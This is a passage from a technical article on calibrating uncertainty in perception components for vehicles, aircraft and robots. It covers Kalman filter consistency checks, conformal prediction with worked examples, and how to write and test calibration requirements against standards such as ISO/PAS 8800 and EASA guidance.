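With no earlier information about the sign, the filter averages the measurements and reports a variance of 0.25 / 25 = 0.01. Averaging reduces only the independent half of the variance, so the actual variance is 0.125 + 0.125 / 25 = 0.13, and NEES is 13. NIS is only 0.5, because the shared error is in both the prediction and the new measurement and cancels out of their difference. An engineer who looked only at NIS would conclude that the detector's variance was set twice as large as it should be. Halving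 that variance would bring NIS to its ideal value of 1 but raise NEES to 26.

The effect is weaker for moving objects, because the filter then gives old frames less weight. Still, neither calibrated variances nor a good NIS can rule out an overconfident tracker.

*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, notes that developers often relax the Kalman filter's assumptions, add heuristics and still get satisfactory results. However, the usual tracking benchmarks score positions and identities, not the covariance that a planner or fusion algorithm would use.

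### A drone tracker with too high a NEES and too low a NIS

In *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (August 2026), Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel found the same combination in a complete simulated system. In their simulation, a mobile-phone base station tracks a drone by picking up a phone's signals reflected from it. The sensor is a radio receiver with conventional signal processing, not a learned detector, but the diagnosis works the same way for any sensor.

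Their filter estimates four quantities, the drone's horizontal position and velocity, from three measured ones: the length of the signal's path, the rate at which it changes, and the bearing. These are the averages:

| Statistic | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| NEES | 4 | 23.29 |
| NIS | 3 | 0.55 |

NEES indicated that the filter's covariance was nearly six times too small, but NIS indicated that it was too cautious. Gurung and colleagues point out that rescaling the measurement noise covariance R could not correct both problems, since both statistics fall as R increases.

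They trace the overconfidence to the structure of the filter. The measured path was consistently about 8 metres too short, and the errors varied around that bias by only 2.3 metres, while the filter's assumed standard deviation was 8 metres. Successive measurements therefore agreed much more closely than that assumption implied, which helps explain the low NIS, but they were all wrong in the same direction. The filter's assumptions of fixed height and constant velocity also did not match the real geometry and motion closely enough.

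Gurung and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty from such a filter should not be used for gating or fusion. They propose measuring the height with either a second transmitter or an antenna array that also measures elevation. For a camera, the equivalent would be to find the cause of the bias or add a sensor that doesn't share it.

### Inflating the covariance, and what that costs

The quickest remedy is to multiply every reported covariance by a constant. In the first example, a factor of 4 would be exactly right. For the stop sign, no single constant works, because the right factor grows from 3 after 5 frames to 13 after 25.

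If the measurement error covariance R is too large, the tracker reacts late. For example, a filter that estimates only position, from ten frames a second with a gain of 0.5, settles 0.15 metres behind a pedestrian who starts walking at 1.5 metres per second. Multiplying R by 10 lowers the gain to 0.2 and increases the lag to 0.6 metres. A filter that also estimates speed would eventually catch up, but it would still be late when the pedestrian steps off the kerb.

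*Efficient Multi-Timescale Event Representations for Feed-Forward Object Detection* (2026) reports a mild case of lag. Smoothing the centres and sizes of boxes with a Kalman filter lowered average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.918 to 0.911, while smoothing only the sizes left it at 0.918. The likely cause was camera movement that the filter did not model, rather than an inflated covariance, but either problem makes the filter rely too much on its prediction.

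Inflating R also widens the gate. With a prediction variance of 1 m² and a correct R of 1 m², a 95% gate extends 2.8 metres either way. If R is inflated to 10 m², the gate extends 6.5 metres. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker may then attach a cyclist 5 metres away to the pedestrian's track.

### Learning a covariance for each measurement

A covariance that varies with the image avoids the compromise between near and distant objects. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* proposes recalibrating a probabilistic detector's variances and using them as the measurement noise in each frame.

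Evidence that learned covariances can improve a filter comes from a walking robot. In *CoCo-InEKF* (May 2026), Baumgartner, Müller and colleagues estimate a two-legged robot's motion from its joints and inertial sensors. Such filters usually assume that a foot on the ground stays still. Here, a small network predicts a covariance for the velocity of each contact point, rather than classifying each foot as touching or not, so that a slipping foot counts for less. They trained the network through the filter by penalising errors in the estimated velocity.

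The table compares it with other filters on 100 simulated dance sequences. If all of a filter's assumptions held, 95% of its time steps would fall within the NEES limits.

| Filter | Steps within the 95% NEES limits | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned yes-or-no contact, covariance multiplied by 10 when the network predicts slip | 18.4% | 0.121 |
| True yes-or-no contact from the simulator | 37.7% | 0.176 |
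| Learned covariance | 52.1% | 0.046 |

The learned covariances did better than a fixed tenfold inflation but still left nearly half of the time steps outside the limits. Baumgartner and colleagues note that the filters with estimated yes-or-no contacts were mostly underconfident, so the table doesn't show that learning removed dangerous overconfidence. Their covariances also describe how much a contact point may move, which the filter treats as process noise (uncertainty in the motion) rather than measurement noise. The result is encouraging enough for a camera developer to test the idea, using NEES as the measure.

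Learning also does not solve the stop-sign problem. The detector in that example already outputs the correct variance for every frame, but the filter is still overconfident because the errors are correlated between frames.

### Modelling the repeated error

If developers know roughly how long errors last, they can add the persistent part, b, to the quantities that the filter estimates:

b(next frame) = φ · b(this frame) + new random error

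The number φ is close to 1 for errors that last many frames and 0 for errors that are independent from frame to frame. The developer estimates φ and the size of b from labelled sequences, and should do so separately for different conditions, because an error caused by rain may last longer than one caused by a passing shadow.

For the stop sign, φ is 1 and b has a variance of 0.125. The extended filter correctly reports a variance of 0.13. It can't remove the shared error, because a sign 0.3 metres further away and an error of 0.3 metres produce the same measurements. Another sensor with different errors could distinguish the two. A cruder alternative is to use only frames far enough apart for their errors to be nearly independent, which makes the tracker slower to react.

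### Covariance intersection

Sometimes nobody knows how strongly two errors are correlated, for example when two trackers use the same camera or were trained on the same data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a conservative fusion rule for such cases, and covariance intersection is the best-known one. It combines two estimates a and b, with covariances A and B, as follows:

P⁻¹ = ω · A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) · B⁻¹

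x = P · (ω · A⁻¹ · a + (1 − ω) · B⁻¹ · b)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and developers usually choose it to make P as small as possible. P is conservative in Forsling and colleagues' sense for any correlation between a and b, as long as A and B are also conservative. The method can't correct for a detector that reports an error variance of 0.25 when the true value is 1.

Suppose a camera track has a variance of 4 m² in distance and 0.25 m² sideways, and a radar track has the reverse. If the errors are independent, the ordinary Kalman combination has a variance of 0.24 m² in both directions. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives 0.47 m² in both. This is about twice as large, and it exceeds the camera's own sideways variance, but it remains valid even if the two errors are correlated.

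The next table shows the results of applying the remedies to the 25 measurements of the stop sign. Covariance intersection gives the same variance as a single frame, since all 25 measurements might contain the same error.

| Treatment | Reported variance | Actual variance | NEES | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct variance for each frame, no allowance for correlation | 0.01 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.5 |
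| Variance halved to make NIS equal 1 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 26 | 1 |
| Variance multiplied by 13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Shared error modelled as an extra quantity | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance intersection | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.25, depending on ω | 0.5 to 1 | – |

Within a single camera's tracker, modelling the shared error is the best option if the developer has labelled sequences to measure how long errors last. Covariance intersection is suited to combining tracks from separately developed systems, because the supplier of one system rarely knows enough about the other to model how their errors are related.

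## Guaranteeing coverage with conformal prediction

Some software can work without a probability or a covariance. For example, a planner that only has to keep clear of a pedestrian can use a region that contains the pedestrian in a stated share of cases. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the size of that region. It assumes nothing about the shape of the errors or the quality of the network, so it also works with a network that the developer can't inspect.

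### Split conformal prediction step by step

Split conformal prediction, the usual version, sizes the regions using data kept separate from the training data. Let α be the miss rate the developer will accept.

1. Choose an error measure that grows as the output gets worse, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and true position. The literature calls it a nonconformity score.
2. Freeze the network, run it on n labelled cases that it has not trained on, and compute the error for each. These cases form the calibration set.
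3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In operation, output every answer whose error would be at most q. For a position, this is the prediction plus or minus q.

With 19 cases and an accepted miss rate of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest errors are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres, q is 1.1 metres. If the detector then places a stop sign at 30 metres, the interval is 28.9 to 31.1 metres.

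For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the score of the true class. If q is 0.85, the output is the set of all classes with a score of at least 0.15. In the earlier example of a network that detects aircraft, image 1 would get all three labels, image 2 "rotorcraft or fixed-wing", and image 3 only "background". The scores don't have to be calibrated for the coverage guarantee to hold.

### Why the guarantee holds

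The proof assumes only that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

Put all n + 1 errors in one list and suppose there are no ties. Because the order carries no information, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The region misses the truth only if the new error is larger than the k-th smallest calibration error, which means that its rank is above k. Therefore

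P(region contains the truth) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties can only raise this probability, and rounding up adds less than 1 / (n + 1). In the example, the probability is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

If k is larger than n, no calibration error has rank k, so the region must be unlimited. A finite region therefore requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, which means at least 9 cases for a miss rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

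### One calibration set instead of many

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a developer normally calibrates once and ships the result. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeated the calibration with many different sets of colon tissue images in nine classes, aiming for 90% coverage. With 10 cases per set, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases per set, this shortfall disappeared.

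According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage that one calibration set of independent cases achieves is at least as good as a draw from the distribution Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)). For α = 0.001 and n = 999, q is the largest of the 999 errors. The chance that all 999 errors fall below a limit with a true miss rate of 0.003 is 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or about 5%. So there is about a 5% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.003, three times the target, and a 37% chance that it exceeds 0.001.

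More cases bring the miss rate closer to the target of 0.001:

| Calibration cases | Error used as the limit | Miss rate exceeded with 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | Largest | 0.0030 |
| 4,999 | 5th largest | 0.0018 |
| 9,999 | 10th largest | 0.0016 |
| 99,999 | 100th largest | 0.0012 |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 cases are enough for most purposes. This is sensible advice for a miss rate of 10% but poor advice for a miss rate of 0.1%. At 10%, 1,000 cases keep coverage between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time, according to calculations in *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

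A developer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 0.001 can use the largest error from 2,995 cases as the margin. The zero-error test requires the same number of cases, because setting the margin at the largest of n errors is equivalent to finding no errors beyond it. Conformal prediction therefore needs as many cases as the binomial bounds do, but it also provides a way to choose the margin.

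Checking the result takes still more data because a finite test set adds its own randomness to the measured coverage (*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, 2025).

### Railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, applied the method to a detector that locates light signals beside French railway lines. They took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and used 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. They wanted the detector's box to contain the whole signal in 90% of detections.

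The raw boxes enclosed the whole object in only 10.6% of cases. Even close-fitting boxes would do so only one time in 16 if each side were equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the object, independently of the other sides. Widening every box by a fixed number of pixels raised coverage to 92.1%, and widening it in proportion to its size gave 89.4%. The proportional margins added 21% to 37% of the box's width or height on each side, which more than doubled its area.

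A box has four sides, so Andéol and colleagues allowed each side a miss rate of 2.5%. This keeps the chance of a miss on any side to at most 10%, but it is often too cautious because the same boxes tend to fail on several sides. A larger study, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), instead used the worst of the four side errors as a single error measure. With this change, side lengths for DiffusionDet, the most accurate of three pretrained detectors, grew by a factor of 1.53 instead of 1.88, and coverage was 92% instead of 96%.

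These guarantees cover only signals that the detector finds. If it finds 80% of the signals and its boxes fully contain 90% of those, only 72% of all signals are fully inside a box.

### Conformal risk control

To include missed signals, Andéol and colleagues used conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. The loss can be the share of signals in an image that the boxes don't completely cover, so an image in which the detector finds one of two signals has a loss of at least 0.5. The loss must have a maximum B and must never rise as the margin λ grows. The developer then takes the smallest margin for which

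n / (n + 1) · (average loss on the calibration images) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next image as a complete failure. With 1,000 calibration images, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those images must be at most 9.91%. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same margin as split conformal prediction.

The larger study used 3,414 images from 41 lines and compared three requirements. The table gives the factor by which the sides of the boxes had to grow when every side moved by the same number of pixels:

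| Detector | At least 75% of signals fully covered, in 90% of images | Average share of signals not fully covered at most 10% | Average share of signal area missed at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| DETR, retrained on railway images | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |
| YOLOv5, retrained on railway images | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR and YOLOv5, pretrained | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

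The last row shows what happens when a detector misses too many signals. If it draws no boxes on an image that contains a signal, the loss is 1 at any margin, because there is no box to widen. The retrained YOLOv5 needed the smallest margins when only detected signals counted, because it drew few but accurate boxes. It needed by far the largest margins when missed signals counted too. A supplier could report only the margins for detected signals.

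The 10% limit is weaker than it looks, because images without any signal count as zero loss. If a third of the images were empty, an average loss of 10% would allow an average loss of 15% in the images with signals. A requirement should therefore average only over images with at least one object.

### Runway detection and conformal mAP

An aircraft that lands using a camera might first find the runway, then crop the image to the detected box and look for the runway's corners inside it. If the box cuts off a corner, the position estimate becomes less accurate. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) used conformal prediction to widen the boxes from two small YOLO detectors, and tested them on LARD, a collection of synthetic and real images of runways during approach. With an accepted miss rate of 30%, the widened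 boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels.

They also propose conformal mAP, a version of mean average precision that counts a detection as correct only if its IoU is high enough and its box contains the entire runway:

| | Ordinary mAP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, raw boxes | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, fixed margin | 92.7% | 56.9% |
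| YOLOv6, raw boxes | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, fixed margin | 95.1% | 55.8% |

The raw detectors look nearly perfect on the ordinary measure but useless on the one that matches the landing system's next step. This is good evidence for choosing a measure based on what the component that uses the detections needs.

The values near 57% follow almost directly from the coverage. Each image contains one runway, so a box that fails to contain it lowers both precision and recall. If the detector's scores don't separate the boxes that contain the runway from those that don't, the area under the curve is roughly the coverage squared, and 0.77² is 0.59. By the same reasoning, a conformal mAP of 90% would require coverage of about 95%. Conformal mAP therefore adds little to a report that already states coverage, ordinary mAP and the size of the margins. It also doesn't indicate whether a miss rate is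 acceptable, and a 30% miss rate surely isn't acceptable for a landing aid without other safeguards.

### Robot navigation with a bound on missed obstacles

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) deals with a problem that the camera studies avoid. A robot's perception affects its path, which affects the views it gets. Widening the boxes changes the path, so the robot may see chairs from angles that were rare in the calibration data.

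Their solution is to treat a whole room as one case. They simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each and ran a pretrained 3D detector from up to 2,000 robot positions per room. The error for a room is the smallest margin that must be added to the boxes so that they contain every visible chair at every sampled position. Since this margin covers the worst position, the guarantee doesn't depend on where the robot goes, if the sampled positions represent the room well.

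They accepted obstacles outside the boxes in up to 15% of new rooms and wanted this limit to hold with 99% probability for their one calibration set. With 400 rooms, that meant choosing the margin for a miss rate of about 11%, which gave 0.75 metres. Averaging over positions instead of taking the worst gave a margin of only 0.05 metres, but in simulation the robot then mistook occupied space for free space in 54% of rooms, and in 64% when they changed one setting of the planner. With the larger margin, the rates were 0% before the change and 2% after it.

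A margin of 0.75 metres would block many paths. The robot therefore treats space as occupied only if every view so far has marked it as occupied, so the blocked area shrinks as the robot moves. The guarantee still holds because it covers all positions in a room at once. With a separate guarantee for each frame, every new view would add to the risk of deleting a real chair from the map.

Dixit and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real room layouts. It stayed safe in 90% of them but hit a chair in half when it used the small margin. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate between 2% and 27%, so the trials alone can't confirm the 15% limit. The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, more than most of the simulated ones, which makes the assumption of exchangeability less plausible. The guarantee covers only static obstacles that the robot can see, so the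 planner has to allow for hidden ones.

### Coverage in every condition

Coverage, like calibration, can be right on average but too low at night. Engineers would prefer 90% coverage for every input, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to language models, notes that no finite data set can guarantee this exactly without further assumptions. This is because the same image almost never occurs twice, so the calibration cases contain no information about a particular image unless the developer assumes that similar images have similar errors. Without that assumption, only an unlimited region could guarantee the coverage.

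Group-wise conformal prediction partly solves this by repeating the procedure in each slice, with one q for day and another for night. The guarantee then holds within each slice, as long as the vehicle can identify which slice it is in. Each slice also needs its own data, so a miss rate of 0.001 requires at least 31,968 cases across 32 slices. A label-wise variant repeats the procedure for each true class, so that good coverage of cars can't hide poor coverage of pedestrians.

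For overlapping slices, such as "night" and "pedestrian", the developer can fit a limit that varies with chosen features of the input. The method then guarantees coverage when the cases are weighted by any function from a chosen family. Including one function for each slice guarantees coverage in every slice, but coverage can still fail in a condition the developer left out, such as low sun. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents measures of how far a method falls short of coverage for every input, which could help find conditions the developer missed.

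### Video and changed conditions

Thirty frames of one pedestrian are not exchangeable with a frame from a new drive, because their errors are correlated. Andéol and colleagues left at least five seconds between the frames of the larger study, which removes most repeated views of a signal, but images from the same video still share a camera and weather. For a claim about new railway lines, it is safer to count each line as one case. With 41 lines, the lowest miss rate conformal prediction can guarantee is 1/42, or 2.4%.

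The general solution is to define cases so that they are independent of one another, as Dixit and colleagues did with rooms. For a camera, each pedestrian could be one case, with the error defined as the worst across all frames showing that pedestrian. The guarantee then covers the whole encounter, but the developer needs 999 pedestrians for a miss rate of 0.001, however many frames each one appears in.

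Coverage is harder to guarantee when conditions change. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that a change in the inputs can make coverage fail catastrophically, even if the relation between input and answer stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for such a change with the importance weights described earlier. It sorts the calibration errors as before, but counts each in proportion to its weight and treats the new case as an infinite error with its own weight.

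In the earlier example of a fleet that starts to drive more at night, a night case has a weight of 3. With 999 calibration cases, the weights add up to about 1,000, so a new night case accounts for about 0.3% of the total. That is more than the accepted 0.1%, so the region becomes unlimited. The developer would need about 3,000 calibration cases to get a finite region at night. The correction also relies on the same assumptions as importance weighting.

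Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the working miss rate after each case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − mₜ)

Here mₜ is 1 if the last region missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches α for any sequence of cases. Because this guarantee is an average over time, it offers little protection at the moment fog appears. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, so the system might miss 12 times in a row before the region becomes unlimited.

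The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check that prediction a second later if it tracks the pedestrian reliably, but a detector that misses a pedestrian gets no such correction.

### What the guarantee is worth as certification evidence

Zouzou and colleagues see conformal prediction as a step towards certifying machine learning in aircraft, but Andéol and colleagues think the method alone is unlikely to reach low enough risk levels. The evidence favours the second view, because the three applications accepted miss rates of 10%, 30% and 15%, all at least a hundred times the 0.1% discussed above.

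Reaching a miss rate of 0.1% takes more than additional data. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that coverage holds however poor the model is, but nothing guarantees that the output is informative. For example, a set that always contains every class has perfect coverage but is useless. At a 0.1% miss rate, the rare large errors determine the margin, so a single detection on the wrong side of the road can make every box enormous. Andéol and colleagues saw a mild version of this when having to cover one more distant signal greatly increased the margin. Dividing the error measure by the network's own uncertainty estimate can keep margins small for easy cases, but only if that estimate ranks the cases well.

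To reduce missed objects, the developer can let λ lower the detector's score threshold as well as widen its boxes. The detector then finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. The developer also has to set a limit on false alarms, because conformal risk control, as used for the railway signals, does not account for them.

The guarantee is still useful evidence if the developer states in the safety argument what a case is, how they sampled the cases, and how likely this particular calibration set is to give coverage below the nominal level. An assessor should spend most of the review on these statements, because the mathematics can't support them and the proof is correct and only five lines long.

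### How coverage differs from a calibrated probability

A calibrated probability varies from output to output, while conformal prediction fixes in advance how often its sets will contain the correct label and lets their size vary. A 90% guarantee is an average over all sets, so some kinds of set can be right less often. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sets contain two labels and always include the correct one, while the other 800 contain a single label that is correct 700 times. Coverage is exactly 90%, but a system that acts only on single-label sets is wrong 12.5% of the time.

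*CLEAR* notes that a method can have perfect average coverage and still rank its uncertainties arbitrarily. A fallback that starts when the prediction region gets large therefore needs a separate test of that ranking.

Mao and colleagues combine the two ideas in their predictor of whether a car will stay on the track. They group the predicted probabilities into bins, resample each bin many times, and use the ranked gaps between predicted and observed safety to put a band around the prediction. Each case comes from an independent run, which avoids the problem with video. But the guarantee is relative to the binned validation data, so the band should not be treated as a bound on errors in new conditions.

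Which consumers can use a coverage guarantee depends on what they do with it:

| Consumer | Can it use a coverage guarantee? |
|---|---|
| Planner that keeps clear of occupied space | Yes, if the guarantee also counts missed objects |
| Later stage that needs the whole object in a crop | Yes, for detected objects |
| Runtime monitor that reacts to large sets or regions | Yes, after a separate test of the ranking |
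| Gate that acts only on single-label sets | Only if the developer also limits the error rate among those sets |
| Probabilistic fusion | No, it needs calibrated probabilities |
| Kalman filter | No, it needs a covariance and the correlation between frames |
| Planner that weighs expected harm | No, it needs the probability of each harmful outcome |

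## Writing a calibration requirement and checking it in service

A supplier has to meet a limit on calibration error, coverage or covariance only if a contract, standard or regulation contains one. Standards and regulations seldom require more than some measure of uncertainty, so the company that builds the vehicle or aircraft will usually have to write the limit into the supplier's contract.

### What standards and regulations ask for

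*Road vehicles* (2024), ISO's specification ISO/PAS 8800, covers how to derive safety requirements that manage uncertainty and how to design metrics and thresholds. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too fast for detailed requirements on products or processes, so the specification focuses on principles for arguing the safety of each project. It puts typical machine learning metrics in an "informative" annex, so developers can conform without using them.

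The closest aviation text to a calibration requirement is the 2024 concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA says that an applicant for approval should design the system to indicate its confidence in each output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". The system should also monitor whether that confidence stays within a specified level and record the result. None of these objectives limits the gap between stated confidence and observed correctness, so a component that reports 0.97 confidence and is right 86% of the time could meet them.

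*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), an annex from a working group of the European Defence Agency, lists "uncertainty calibration" among five ways to evaluate reliability but sets no limit for it. The only metric it gives for "model correctness", a term it defines using a draft aviation standard, is accuracy.

| Text | Status | Treatment of confidence and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | Guidance on managing uncertainty and choosing metrics; no general limit |
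| ISO 21448:2022 | Voluntary standard | Requires acceptable risk from performance limitations; leaves calibration to the developer |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Technical report | General guidance on AI in safety functions, no requirements |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Requires a safety case with metrics; leaves the acceptable values to the manufacturer |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary German specification | Deals specifically with uncertainty quantification in machine learning |
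| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | Requires appropriate accuracy and robustness; does not mention calibration |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, not definitive | Recommends a confidence indication and a monitor for it |
| EDA's annex | List of properties and metrics | Mentions calibration as a metric |

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements. A contract can make a voluntary text binding by citing it. EASA can refer to its concept paper in an individual certification project, so the paper's objectives may matter to an applicant well before they become rules.

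Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A provider could also declare a calibration figure there, but doesn't have to.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the section of the AI Act that includes Article 15 (EASA, 2026). EASA's terms of reference base this rulemaking on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the confidence objectives may well reappear in the new rules.

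The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses and a second proposal was to follow. Meanwhile, on 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with ten weeks for comments. Issue 03 extends the guidance to advanced automation and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

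The accompanying industry standard is also late. ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. A contract that relies on any of these documents should therefore name the exact draft or issue.

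### A requirement, part by part

Take a delivery vehicle with a camera component that classifies the next 60 metres of its path as "clear" or "blocked". A short requirement might be:

*In each slice, "clear" outputs scored 0.99 or more shall be wrong at most 1% of the time, shown at 95% confidence.*

The 1% is only for illustration and would be far too high for a vehicle that relied on this component alone. The sentence also leaves several things open, which the full requirement has to settle:

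| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and score band | "Clear" outputs with a score of at least 0.99 after recalibration |
| Correctness rule | Wrong if the path contains any object taller than 15 centimetres |
| Slices | Eight combinations of day or night, dry or wet, and town or country |
| Direction of error | Overconfidence; other requirements deal with underconfidence |
| Bound | At most 1% wrong |
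| Statistical confidence | 95% by the exact binomial bound, with one randomly chosen frame per stretch of road |
| Shift conditions | Applies down to 200 metres of visibility and with up to 5% of the lens dirty |
| What the consumer may assume | A 99% chance that the path is clear, on average over the slice, however high the score |

Specifications can easily omit the last part. Passing a test of a 1% error limit does not justify confidence scores above 0.99, so either the component caps its scores at 0.99 or the developer adds a stricter requirement for a band of higher scores.

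The 1% bound has to come from an analysis of what happens when the vehicle hits an obstacle. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so a component supplier can't set the bound alone.

### Four errors pass and five fail

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 independent outputs in the band for one slice. With four errors, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 0.91%, which meets the requirement, but a fifth error raises it to 1.05%, which is too high. The component therefore needs an observed error rate of 0.4% or lower in this sample to support a claim of 1%.

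As with the zero-error test, good components can fail by chance:

| True error rate in the band | Chance of passing one slice | Chance of passing all eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 0.5% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 97% |

A supplier who sees this table before signing will either aim for an error rate of 0.1% or ask for a larger test. With 10,000 outputs per slice, a component can make up to 83 errors and still pass, so one with a true error rate of 0.5% is almost certain to pass.

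### How to pass with a useless component

A component that never reports 0.99 satisfies the short requirement, because no output falls in the band. The supplier can prove this by showing the line of code that caps the score at 0.98. This is better proof than any test, and it answers an assessor who objects that a test with no samples shows nothing.

A component that always answers "clear" with a score of 0.99 never detects an obstacle, but it can pass too. If only 0.3% of the stretches in a slice are blocked, it makes about three errors in 1,000 outputs and has an 82% chance of passing. It is slightly underconfident, because it is right 99.7% of the time.

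A component can also pass because most of the test data are easy. If 800 of the 1,000 stretches are straight and all four errors occur in the 200 bends, the component passes despite being wrong 2% of the time in bends. A supplier can also keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. If 20 versions are all wrong 1% of the time and each is tested on new data, there is a 44% chance that at least one will pass a given slice.

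Further requirements close these gaps. For the path component, they could be:

- **Accuracy:** in each slice, the component calls at most 2% of blocked stretches "clear", at any score.
- **Discrimination:** it calls at most 0.5% of blocked stretches "clear" with a score of 0.99 or more. A component that uses up its 2% allowance for errors must therefore give at least three quarters of those errors a lower score.
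- **Availability:** at least 98% of clear stretches get the output "clear" with a score of 0.99 or more.
- **Test conduct:** the customer fixes the mix of bends, distances and obstacles before the test, and limits the number of attempts.

The component that never reports 0.99 fails on availability, and the one that always answers "clear" fails on accuracy. Showing with 95% confidence that a component meets the discrimination requirement takes 598 blocked stretches per slice without a confident error. Ordinary driving may not include that many, so the developer will probably have to stage some on a test track.

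### When underconfidence is a hazard

A score that is too low can also be dangerous, because the fallback it triggers has its own risks. If the vehicle passes 500 clear stretches a day, 98% availability allows ten needless slowdowns and 90% allows 50.

Users can also lose trust in a system that reports low confidence too often. EASA's concept paper warns that poor reliability and bad experience can make users distrust a system so much that they turn it off, and EASA (2026) lists both over-trust and under-trust among the problems that AI brings to aviation. A pilot who gets 20 low-confidence warnings in a day, 18 of them needless, may well react late to the other two.

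A supplier could meet a poorly worded limit on underconfidence by making more errors. For example, the limit might say that outputs scored between 0.8 and 0.9 must be correct at most 95% of the time. An availability requirement avoids this problem, because extra errors never help to satisfy it. For fusion software, which needs scores that are neither too high nor too low, the developer can instead limit the gap between the mean score and the share of outputs that are correct, and set a minimum accuracy separately.

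Some underconfidence in good conditions may be worth accepting. Hekler and colleagues found that it offset part of the overconfidence that image corruption caused, so a requirement can reasonably allow more underconfidence than overconfidence.

### The requirement in a safety argument

A safety argument connects a claim to evidence and states the assumptions on which the connection depends. Here the main claim is that the planner may treat the chance of an obstacle as at most 1% when the component reports "clear" with a score of at least 0.99. It needs several supporting claims:

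| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of these outputs are wrong in each slice | Binomial test on 1,000 stretches per slice | The stretches are independent and typical of operation |
| The labels are correct | A second team relabels a random sample | The labellers don't make the same mistakes as the component |
| The vehicle notices when it leaves the tested conditions | Graded tests of the visibility monitor | The monitor works as well on the road as in the test |
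| The vehicle runs the software that passed | Version records and a replay of test images on the vehicle's hardware | Nobody changes the camera, correction or threshold afterwards |
| The planner uses the score as intended | Code review and a cap at 0.99 | No other software reads the score |

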